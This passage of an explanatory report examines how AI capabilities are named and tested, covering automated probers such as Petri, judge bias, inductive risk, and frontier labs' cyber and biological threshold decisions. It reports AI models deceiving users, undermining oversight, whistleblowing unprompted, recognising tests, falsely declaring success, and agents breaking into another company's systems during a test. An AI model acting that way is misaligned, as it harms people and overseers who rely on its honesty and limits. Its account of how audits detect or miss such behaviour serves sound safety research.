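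Sceptics often rely on a different argument, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy. It holds that a model with a certain ability would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so if the model fails at one, the ability probably doesn't explain its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a tutor whose pupil does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably wonder whether the pupil had memorised the questions.

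They accept the principle but think people apply it too quickly. A failure may have another cause. They also raise what they call the specificity problem, which is that no one can say a failure counts against an ability before deciding which tasks the ability must cover. For example, most people feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. A system that never feels this discomfort has no beliefs if the discomfort is part of having a belief, but its absence is irrelevant if it just usually goes with beliefs in humans. People who disagree about the model have often made different decisions about what an ability must cover without noticing.

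A similar question is whether a test problem is new to the model. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies and the surgeon who says "that boy is my son" is his mother. When a tester changed the story so that the mother died, some models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which looks like a memorised answer. Testers call for unfamiliar questions to rule out such answers, but nobody has said how unfamiliar a question must be, and people's scores also depend on what they have met before.

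The reply works against anyone who dismisses theory of mind because a model failed one test with a transparent bag. It is much weaker against Summerfield and colleagues, who mainly object to the quality of the evidence for a trait. To answer that objection, a researcher needs comparison conditions and a theory that predicts results in advance, and a good excuse for the failures doesn't help. Lindsey's study and Lederman and Mahowald's study meet this standard fairly well, because the researchers looked for more mundane explanations and reported what they found.

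Grzankowski and colleagues would allow words such as "knows" and "believes" fairly freely, as people do with animals, because these words can be understood without assuming much about what happens inside the model. They want more caution about attributing consciousness. A model's report of an experience is weak evidence that it had one, since the model learned from people's reports of their own experiences.

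### Three questions to ask of a name

Someone who reads that a model "reasons", "plans" or "introspects" can test the claim by asking three things.

The name of a capability implies predictions about tasks the model hasn't been tested on. It is best to write some of these down before running any tests, and to choose ones far from the original task. If a model passes false-belief stories, for example, a negotiation in which one side is missing a crucial fact is a better test than another false-belief story. Predictions that come true under these conditions justify the name.

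The tester asks which rival explanation also fits the results, then looks for a case where the two explanations predict different behavior, as Ullman did with his altered stories and Lederman and Mahowald did with the wrong guesses. If nobody can think of such a case, there is no reason yet to prefer the more ambitious name.

A plainer description than the capability's name, such as "solves school mathematics problems in words", loses nothing if that is all anyone has tested. But people should keep the name if the plain description has to keep growing to cover new things the model turns out to do, and they could have predicted each one from the name. Physics kept the term "temperature" for much the same reason.

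A claim that holds up poorly can be revised instead of discarded. The last step of the procedure that Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt from educational testing is to narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports and then check it again.

The questions are useful in the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. If AGI is loosely defined as a machine that can do anything a human mind can do, calling Astra AGI implies an enormous number of predictions. Astra would have to learn an unfamiliar job from colleagues over several months, recover from its own mistakes without help, and know when to ask questions. Success at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games tests few of these predictions. Astra's failure to solve most of the open Erdős problems is not a counterexample, because human mathematicians hadn't solved them either.

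Astra may have scored 99.9% on the games because it has general intelligence, or because it is very good at working out the rules of small, self-contained games when the harness preserves its earlier reasoning. The two explanations imply different results on tasks that last for weeks, have no clear score, or depend on other people, so testing those would help distinguish them. The drop to 62.7% in the Standard harness fits the second, narrower explanation slightly better, though a person who had to play from scribbled notes might do worse too.

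ARC Prize's condition is that an AGI should manage with a minimal interface. It implies that a model must succeed at the games to be called an AGI, but it doesn't settle what else is required. Even a score of 100% in the Standard harness would only have removed one reason not to call a model an AGI.

Astra can learn new puzzle games and play them efficiently by human standards, given a harness that retains its reasoning. This plainer description covers everything ARC Prize measured. Two people could accept it and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, because they mean different things by the term. They would make more progress if each named a task that would change their mind.

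## Can AI systems do the probing?

Someone has to devise and run the tasks that would settle a dispute like the one over Astra. Few people do this work, and they mostly try familiar tasks, such as a favourite riddle or a question from their own field. A language model can write and run thousands of tasks for a few hundred dollars, and researchers hope it will also try things that would not have occurred to them.

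### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a program in which one model, the scientist, explores the abilities of another, the subject. The same model can play both parts. The scientist writes each idea as a "task family", a short piece of Python code containing two related tasks, their instructions and a scoring function. If a task has one right answer, the function checks for it. If the task is to write a story or argue a legal case, the function asks GPT-4o to judge the result. The program then repeats this loop:

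1. The scientist reads one earlier task family in full and summaries of others. They come from an archive that starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!"
2. It proposes a new family and revises it up to five times. It sees how the subject did, so it can correct faulty code or change the difficulty.
3. GPT-4o compares the proposal with the five most similar families in the archive and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
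4. The subject makes five attempts, and a success rate of at least 60% counts as a success.
5. The family and its result go into the archive, where they can influence later proposals.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was scientist, subject and judge. After 5,000 rounds, which cost about $450, the archive held 1,330 new task families in 25 groups, from Sudoku to contract drafting. About a fifth of proposals were still passing the novelty check at the end. Some of the failures were odd. For example, when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12.

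The choice of scientist made a large difference. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the tasks for GPT-4o, the archive grew to 2,873 families, many of them about quantum biology, invented languages or music inspired by physics. GPT-4o's abilities were the same in both experiments, so the archive partly reflects the scientist's choice of tasks. Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o as its own scientist three times, for 500 rounds each, and got similar topics every time, which they call a stable "capability signature" of the subject. It could equally be a signature of the scientist, since GPT-4o proposed broadly similar topics when the subject was Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. An automated prober is also limited to the tasks it can generate, and Lu and colleagues sensibly recommend using several probers.

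### Checking the scores

Lu and colleagues paid people online to check the tasks and GPT-4o's scores. These raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, which would leave about 100 faulty ones among the 1,330. Their verdicts on the answers mostly agreed with those of the automated judge, which was slightly too lenient. The F1 score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement between the human raters and the judge was weakest on the hardest tasks, which matter most for a frontier model. The share of answers that the raters accepted fell steeply as difficulty rose, while the judge's pass rate hardly changed. But the raters had at most two minutes per task, which is too little to check a proof or a detailed legal argument, so both the raters and the judge may have been unreliable on the hardest tasks.

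The judge passed all of GPT-4o's legal tasks and recipes but only 55% of its advanced mathematics. Mathematics may have been harder for GPT-4o, but a judge can also catch a wrong number more easily than a weak contract.

The program was also poor at picking out surprising results. The raters called about 37% of the tasks surprising, too many to be useful, and GPT-4o's own selections included trivial successes. Lu and colleagues therefore chose the paper's examples by hand, and at least two of the successes they chose are doubtful.

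In one of them, GPT-4o had to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. Read literally, the front view is a square of side 4 with a triangle 3 units high on top, so the object is 7 units tall. The side view makes it 5 units tall, so no object fits both views. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle from the front. The paper presents this answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

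The other is a logic puzzle about five houses, labelled as a variant of Einstein's riddle. Its 15 clues match, almost word for word, a puzzle that *Life International* published in 1962 and that people have copied ever since. Lu and colleagues searched the web to exclude examples that GPT-4o could easily have memorised, and report that they could not find another version, with 17 clues, online. GPT-4o may have memorised the 15-clue version, so its success on that puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning. The hundreds of examples that nobody read probably have similar flaws, since even those that researchers chose and checked do.

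### Petri

Automated Capability Discovery uses questions that a model answers in one reply. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a system that holds longer conversations with a model and lets it use simulated tools. The system mainly tests what a model tends to do, especially whether it shows misaligned behaviour such as deceiving users or evading oversight.

A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, which describes a scenario in ordinary language. One model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates the environment of the target, the model under study. It may invent a company's files and emails and make up the result when the target runs a command. If a line of questioning reveals nothing useful, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. When the conversation ends, a judge model extracts quotations from the transcript and scores it on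 36 dimensions, such as deception and self-preservation. The researcher reads the transcripts that look most interesting and revises the seed instructions.

For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models each served as auditor for every seed, producing 555 transcripts per target, and all five judged every transcript. The transcripts showed deception, attempts to undermine oversight, help with harmful requests, and whistleblowing, in which a model discloses its organisation's apparent wrongdoing without being asked.

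To follow up on the whistleblowing, the researchers read transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, listed four factors that might influence the behavior, and varied each one. Models disclosed less when they were working as assistants to a person, and when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. A dramatic remark such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" measurably affected only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1. Some models tried to report a company for putting clean water into the ocean, though the documents said this was harmless. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models respond partly to the kind of story they seem to be in.

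The automated conversations provided the first impression in this case, and people then did much of the work of turning it into a finding. They proposed explanations and designed comparisons that could distinguish between them. Anthropic still calls the results preliminary.

It also says that Petri is not primarily a benchmark and cannot replace careful human review. A model's score is an average over all the seeds, including many that give it no reason to misbehave, so the score means little except in comparison with other models' scores. Suppose 10 of the 111 seeds tempt a model to deceive, and it does so in five conversations, or 4.5% of the total. Adding 70 seeds without that temptation would lower the figure to 2.8% without any change in the model.

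Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations on a person's idea. Petri therefore works better when a person supplies the idea, and it makes exploring that idea much faster. Researchers took about 15 minutes with Petri to rebuild an experiment on whether models depend on their written reasoning, which had first taken them more than an afternoon to build.

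### Unrealistic scenarios

An auditor that makes up a whole company will make mistakes. Some of Petri's simulated messages were dated 2024, before the target's training data ended. The auditors also wrote unlike people, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as users in a large collection of real chats. In tests of whether a target would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the target's answer showed only how it responded to a leading question.

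Such clues matter because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), sampling behaviour with tools like Petri is the simpler part of finding out what models are likely to do, and their awareness of tests is the more complex part.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) revised the seeds and added another model that checks the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if they seem implausible. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. Anthropic had no firm evidence of how the changes affected models that recognised a test without saying so.

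The revised scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour among ordinary material. As a side effect, several models scored lower for taking drastic action on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had apparently missed or ignored the opportunity. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model behaved well, since it may never have opened the relevant file.

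Material from real products makes scenarios more convincing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of Petri transcripts that passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, though most were still recognisable as tests. The rate at which targets cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about earlier results for that behaviour.

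A later add-on called Dish runs the target inside the scaffold of a real product, with that product's instructions and tools. According to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, the auditor interacts with the target as a human user would. This leaves fewer invented details for the target to detect and makes the results more specific to that product.

### Judging models by how they solve easy tasks

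Automated judges can also search transcripts for information that a benchmark score leaves out. Once several models get nearly every question right, the benchmark is saturated, and its scores no longer distinguish them. Their transcripts might still show differences, because one model may reach the answer directly while another makes several mistakes first.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this on past models. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. They called a question saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all answered it correctly. The judge saw only correct answers to saturated questions and had to help predict how the newer models would do on the harder ones.

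The researchers measured performance on the harder questions with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a model's capability $\theta$ from

$$P(\text{correct}) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $c_i$ is the chance of guessing the answer. A correct answer to a hard question therefore raises the estimate more than a correct answer to an easy one.

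The best method was pairwise judging. The judge read two correct transcripts of the same task and picked the one that seemed to come from the more capable model, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. Its choices were converted into estimates of $\theta$ using comparisons between earlier models whose capabilities were known. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the earlier group.

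That baseline is easy to beat because it ignores how much new models usually improve on old ones. The researchers estimate that average coding capability rose from about 0.3 to 1.3 between late 2025 and early 2026. A baseline that added the usual half-yearly improvement would be a fairer test. Still, comparing transcripts in pairs clearly helped, since scoring them one at a time with the same information about earlier models gave an error of 1.01. By the study's stricter statistical test, pairwise judging beat the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics.

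The judges, calibrated on models from late 2024, failed badly when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. In mathematics, the error was 0.24 for three new models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, while GPT-4 in 2023 and DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024 were only about 1.1 units apart. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, but the predictions were still much worse than for the other models.

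Greater capability alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. In the main experiments, pairwise judging was no less accurate for models far stronger than any in the earlier group. The reasoning models worked differently, so the look of a transcript no longer tracked the model's capability.

Any prober trained or calibrated on earlier models faces this risk, including the scientist model in Automated Capability Discovery when judging what counts as new or difficult. Its estimates will tend to be good for a model that works like its predecessors but may be badly wrong for one that works differently, which is when people need them most. Testing the model on a few new and difficult problems with answers that software can check would give some warning. If the model does much better than the prober predicted, the prober can probably no longer assess it reliably.

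### Shared blind spots

When GPT-4o wrote, answered and scored the same task, a gap in its knowledge could affect all three steps. It might write a question with a false assumption, answer it on that assumption and mark the answer correct. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. When two judges each pass 10% of wrong answers, only 1% of wrong answers will get past both if their errors are independent, but 10% will if the judges make exactly the same mistakes.

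Judges can also favour models from their own developer. In the first Petri experiments, GPT-5 rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as better behaved than other judges did, but its scores for the remaining models were closer to theirs. The two Claude judges' scores agreed more closely than those of any other pair, which could mean that both were accurate or that they shared the same errors. Anthropic averaged the scores of all five judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's bias but cannot remove an error they all make.

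Running code or checking a proof in Lean avoids this problem where possible. Elsewhere, people have to check some of the transcripts themselves. They should include a random sample of those with low scores, because the transcripts the judge flagged won't reveal its blind spots.

### Findings that nobody repeats

The three main experiments in Automated Capability Discovery produced 5,598 task families, and Petri's first release produced 7,770 transcripts. Nobody can investigate them all, so most of the results remain preliminary. Some will be wrong by chance. A model with a true success rate of 70% on a task has about a one in six chance of falling below the 60% threshold in five attempts, in which case the archive will list the task as a failure.

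Choosing the highest-scoring transcripts adds another bias. When the same Petri judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. A transcript with an unusually high first score will therefore tend to score somewhat lower the second time. Rerunning the conversation adds more variation, because the auditor may invent different files and respond differently.

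AI systems could do more of the follow-up as well, but recent results suggest that people should check their work. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) asked models to work out the laws of simulated worlds and examined 50 failed runs. Eight of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and one of GPT-5.5's occurred mainly because the model did not design experiments to separate rival explanations. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed, and one recurring fault was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures. An AI prober with that fault would add false discoveries to its archive.

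Repeating a trial is much easier to automate than explaining it. A team could spend half its budget on new tasks and the other half on rerunning the most interesting ones, with fresh examples and a judge from another developer. It would make fewer discoveries but know how often each result recurs.

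## What happens to findings in safety decisions and published papers?

Once a team knows how often a result recurs, a developer choosing safeguards and a scientist writing a paper may reasonably say different things about the same trials, because their mistakes have different consequences.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments even when they are only deciding what to believe. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The claim that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient should require more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of being wrong about a hypothesis inductive risk.

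A simple calculation shows how far apart two reasonable people can be. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, given everything the testers have seen. Taking no precautions costs $C_m$ if the model has the capability (a missed danger), and taking precautions costs $C_f$ if it doesn't (a false alarm). Precautions have the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

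If missing a dangerous capability would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability $p$ that the model has it is above 1%. A scientist who thinks publishing a false claim is 19 times as bad as missing a discovery should wait until $p$ exceeds 95% before reporting the capability. If both read the same transcripts and put $p$ at 20%, the developer should restrict the model, but the scientist shouldn't yet write that it has the capability.

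Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever knows the consequences of a mistake. Rudner had anticipated this and replied that a scientist who settles on 20% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. In AI, testing and deciding are also hard to separate, because the developer that runs the tests usually makes the decision too. Jeffrey's point still matters in practice, since outsiders can apply their own standard of proof only if the developer tells them enough about the trials.

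Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to the steps before the conclusion. In the dioxin research she described, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes false alarms more likely, and leaving them out makes missed dangers more likely. The consequences of error can therefore affect what goes into the data.

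Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that the evidence required for a safety claim should grow with how severe and irreversible a mistake would be. Navaie cites commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate such a figure. Under this principle, a claim that a model is safe needs more evidence than usual, while a warning that it may be dangerous needs less, because people who hear no warning will tend to treat the model as safe.

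### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level, which is above High, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected ("hardened") critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

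On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It based this on a few days of preliminary tests and expert judgement. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, although it did not claim that the model met either condition.

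OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold because of these precautions, and that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly in response to a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident, so the length of the pause is a poor guide to how seriously OpenAI took the evidence about Astra.

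On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

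OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have recalled from its training data.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or directions. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

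An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Differences in setup might explain this. OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, success in OpenAI's setup would be enough to show that Astra can break into these two targets.

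The first condition requires "many" systems, though, and the system card describes two full successes without giving the number of targets the experts tried. A journal's reviewers would ask for that number, but OpenAI had less reason to wait for it, because two successes against very widely used software already show that overlooking a danger could do serious harm. "Astra meets the Critical threshold" is best read as a decision backed by good evidence, not as a measurement of how often Astra defeats hardened systems.

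The designation also brings checks that OpenAI expects will slow or stop some legitimate work to protect computers. At first, OpenAI is giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

### Three runs in ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no model to sell or release, and it has been careful to claim only what its trials support. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes its tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. One test used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) that takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

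The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access. It said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the range had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. The institute didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers.

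Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at another point in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. By themselves, the two versions' counts are weak evidence of improvement. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate run from about 11% to 60% for the first version and from 31% to 83% for the newer one. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, so chance could easily account for the difference.

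The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and this makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The change from three successes to six hardly matters to a company deciding whether to improve its security, because three were already enough reason to act.

The change matters more to anyone relying on the first evaluation to describe the product. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newer checkpoint also went to Anthropic's partners. Partners who consulted the institute's first report would have read about a weaker version than the one they received. The institute warns that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

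The institute also uses different token budgets for different claims. To measure trends, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on a set of shorter tests, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. It allows 100 million tokens on the ranges, where it wants to know what an attacker might achieve.

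Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches the model on a range of benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. The comparison casts doubt on the idea that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, and it has some support, since GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what either model can do, because it also depends on safeguards, who has access and whether anyone tried to cause one.

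### Thresholds for weapons

Astra's biology results are a modern version of Douglas's liver slides. OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory knowledge that people usually pick up by experience. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level, but it declined to answer many of them. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a success, because a model that won't answer may still know the answer, and Astra scored 90% on that measure.

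These figures imply 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own tests on Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores. On OpenAI's questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Counting refusals as successes is a sensible way to get an upper bound for a safety decision, but a poor way to rank models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

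With refusals counted this way, Astra scored above the warning level on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with certain weapons (*System card*, 2025). The *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes the same safeguards on the next version as "a precautionary measure".

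Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Anthropic can treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities because it has doubts, even if no one has shown that the model can give the help in question. But to say that a model falls short of CB-2, Anthropic needs evidence that the model lacks an ability, and repeated failure provides that only for the setups that testers tried. Anthropic has since released the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, also "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". Since the label covers any model Anthropic has enough doubt about, it can't be used to tell which of them would help most.

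The negative conclusion has become harder to defend. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These statements are consistent only because of how Anthropic words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer version concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing the best specialists seems harder than assisting a team that already has experts, so the same test results might meet the old threshold and not the new one.

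*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the company's reasoning about the later Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it questions the evidence, because perhaps fewer than ten experts took part in the evaluations that required human judgement, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspect that an automated biology task underestimated the model. Anthropic allowed the model a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants could use two to three hours of a specialist's time. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities before release. By Navaie's principle, a claim that a model can't help create a new weapon should require some of the strongest evidence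 in the field, and this evidence seems thin even if the conclusion is right.

### Labels that developers define and score

Companies also name capabilities in announcements that have no direct effect on safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

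Most people expect a good intern to learn on the job, notice when an assignment makes no sense, and perhaps be ready for a permanent post by the end of the summer. OpenAI's definition requires none of this, so the announcement is a narrower claim than the word "intern" suggests, which is a problem of construct validity.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra was below the High level in AI self-improvement. Astra succeeded 78% of the time on 41 real bugs from the company's own research, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold for High.

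Both statements can be true because they apply different standards. But OpenAI sets both standards, runs the tests and scores the results. It gets good publicity when a model meets a research goal, but takes on obligations when one crosses a safety threshold. These incentives are a reason for someone independent to check both results, though nothing here shows that OpenAI skewed either one.

Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, which carries the usual risks of automated judging.

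A percentage like this also depends on how the company divides work into tasks. If people lead ten tasks and Claude leads one, Claude's share is 9%. If the company instead counts Claude's task as ten smaller ones, the share becomes 50% without any change in the work. The rise since February is more informative than the 26%, provided Anthropic used the same rules and rating model throughout.

"Leads" suggests someone who decides what is worth investigating and takes responsibility if the work fails. But in the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. A reader who sees only the 26% might easily conclude that it was close.

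### Old models in new papers

Journal authors have different incentives, but their readers can also draw broader conclusions than the trials support. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured one cause, the gap between the models researchers test and the best models available.

They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. This produced 112,303 results, and their preregistered filter kept 18,574 that actually evaluated such models, in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they calculated

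$$G = \text{ECI}_{\text{best public model when tested}} - \text{ECI}_{\text{model tested}}.$$

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The main weakness is the date of testing, which Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate for most papers because only 18.4% of those with full text available stated it. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the gap found when estimated dates were included.

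Researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful about choosing a model, which would make the 746 papers unrepresentative. Alternatively, the estimated dates may be too late. If researchers tested a model months earlier than estimated, the audit compares it with models that didn't yet exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart and came out nine months apart. At that pace, a dating error of about eight months would explain the whole difference between the two medians. The direction of the finding seems secure, but 10.45 is much less certain than the sample size suggests.

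Some of the gap comes from slow publishing and some from the choice of a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already available. Papers also leave out the setup, a problem the index can't capture. Of the papers that tested reasoning models, 21.2% reported in the full text whether reasoning was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. That setting alone made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness.

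Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such omissions might add up. They multiply the share of performance that remains after each of nine compromises, such as giving the model no tools, and arrive at about 12% of what a frontier system could do. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because multiplication assumes that the factors are independent, and experiments with scaffolds show that they aren't. Four of the nine factors also compare different models, so they reflect other differences besides the named compromise. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge both problems.

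Gringras and Salahshoor estimate, after a statistical correction, that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a class rather than about the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In their hypothetical example, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and its abstract says that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it can't tell that the study tested a small, old model.

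How much harm this does depends on the reader. A patient who distrusts AI because of an outdated abstract may lose little by asking a doctor instead. An official who concludes from a similar abstract that AI can't help criminals may leave a real danger unaddressed. Authors rarely know who will read their work, so they can't choose a standard of proof that suits every reader, but they can at least name the model in the abstract.

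Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. Some would still hold, as McCoy and colleagues' finding about unlikely answers did when they tested o1. Testing an older model is also the right choice when a hospital is still using that model. A study of the newest system can still be wrong for reasons other than the model's age.

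### What reporting standards can fix

If authors can't know what is at stake for their readers, they can at least report enough for readers to judge for themselves. Two proposed standards are meant to get authors to do this, one for developers' safety reports and one for academic papers.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The table pairs one question from each of the checklist's six parts with what OpenAI reported about a virology test of Astra.

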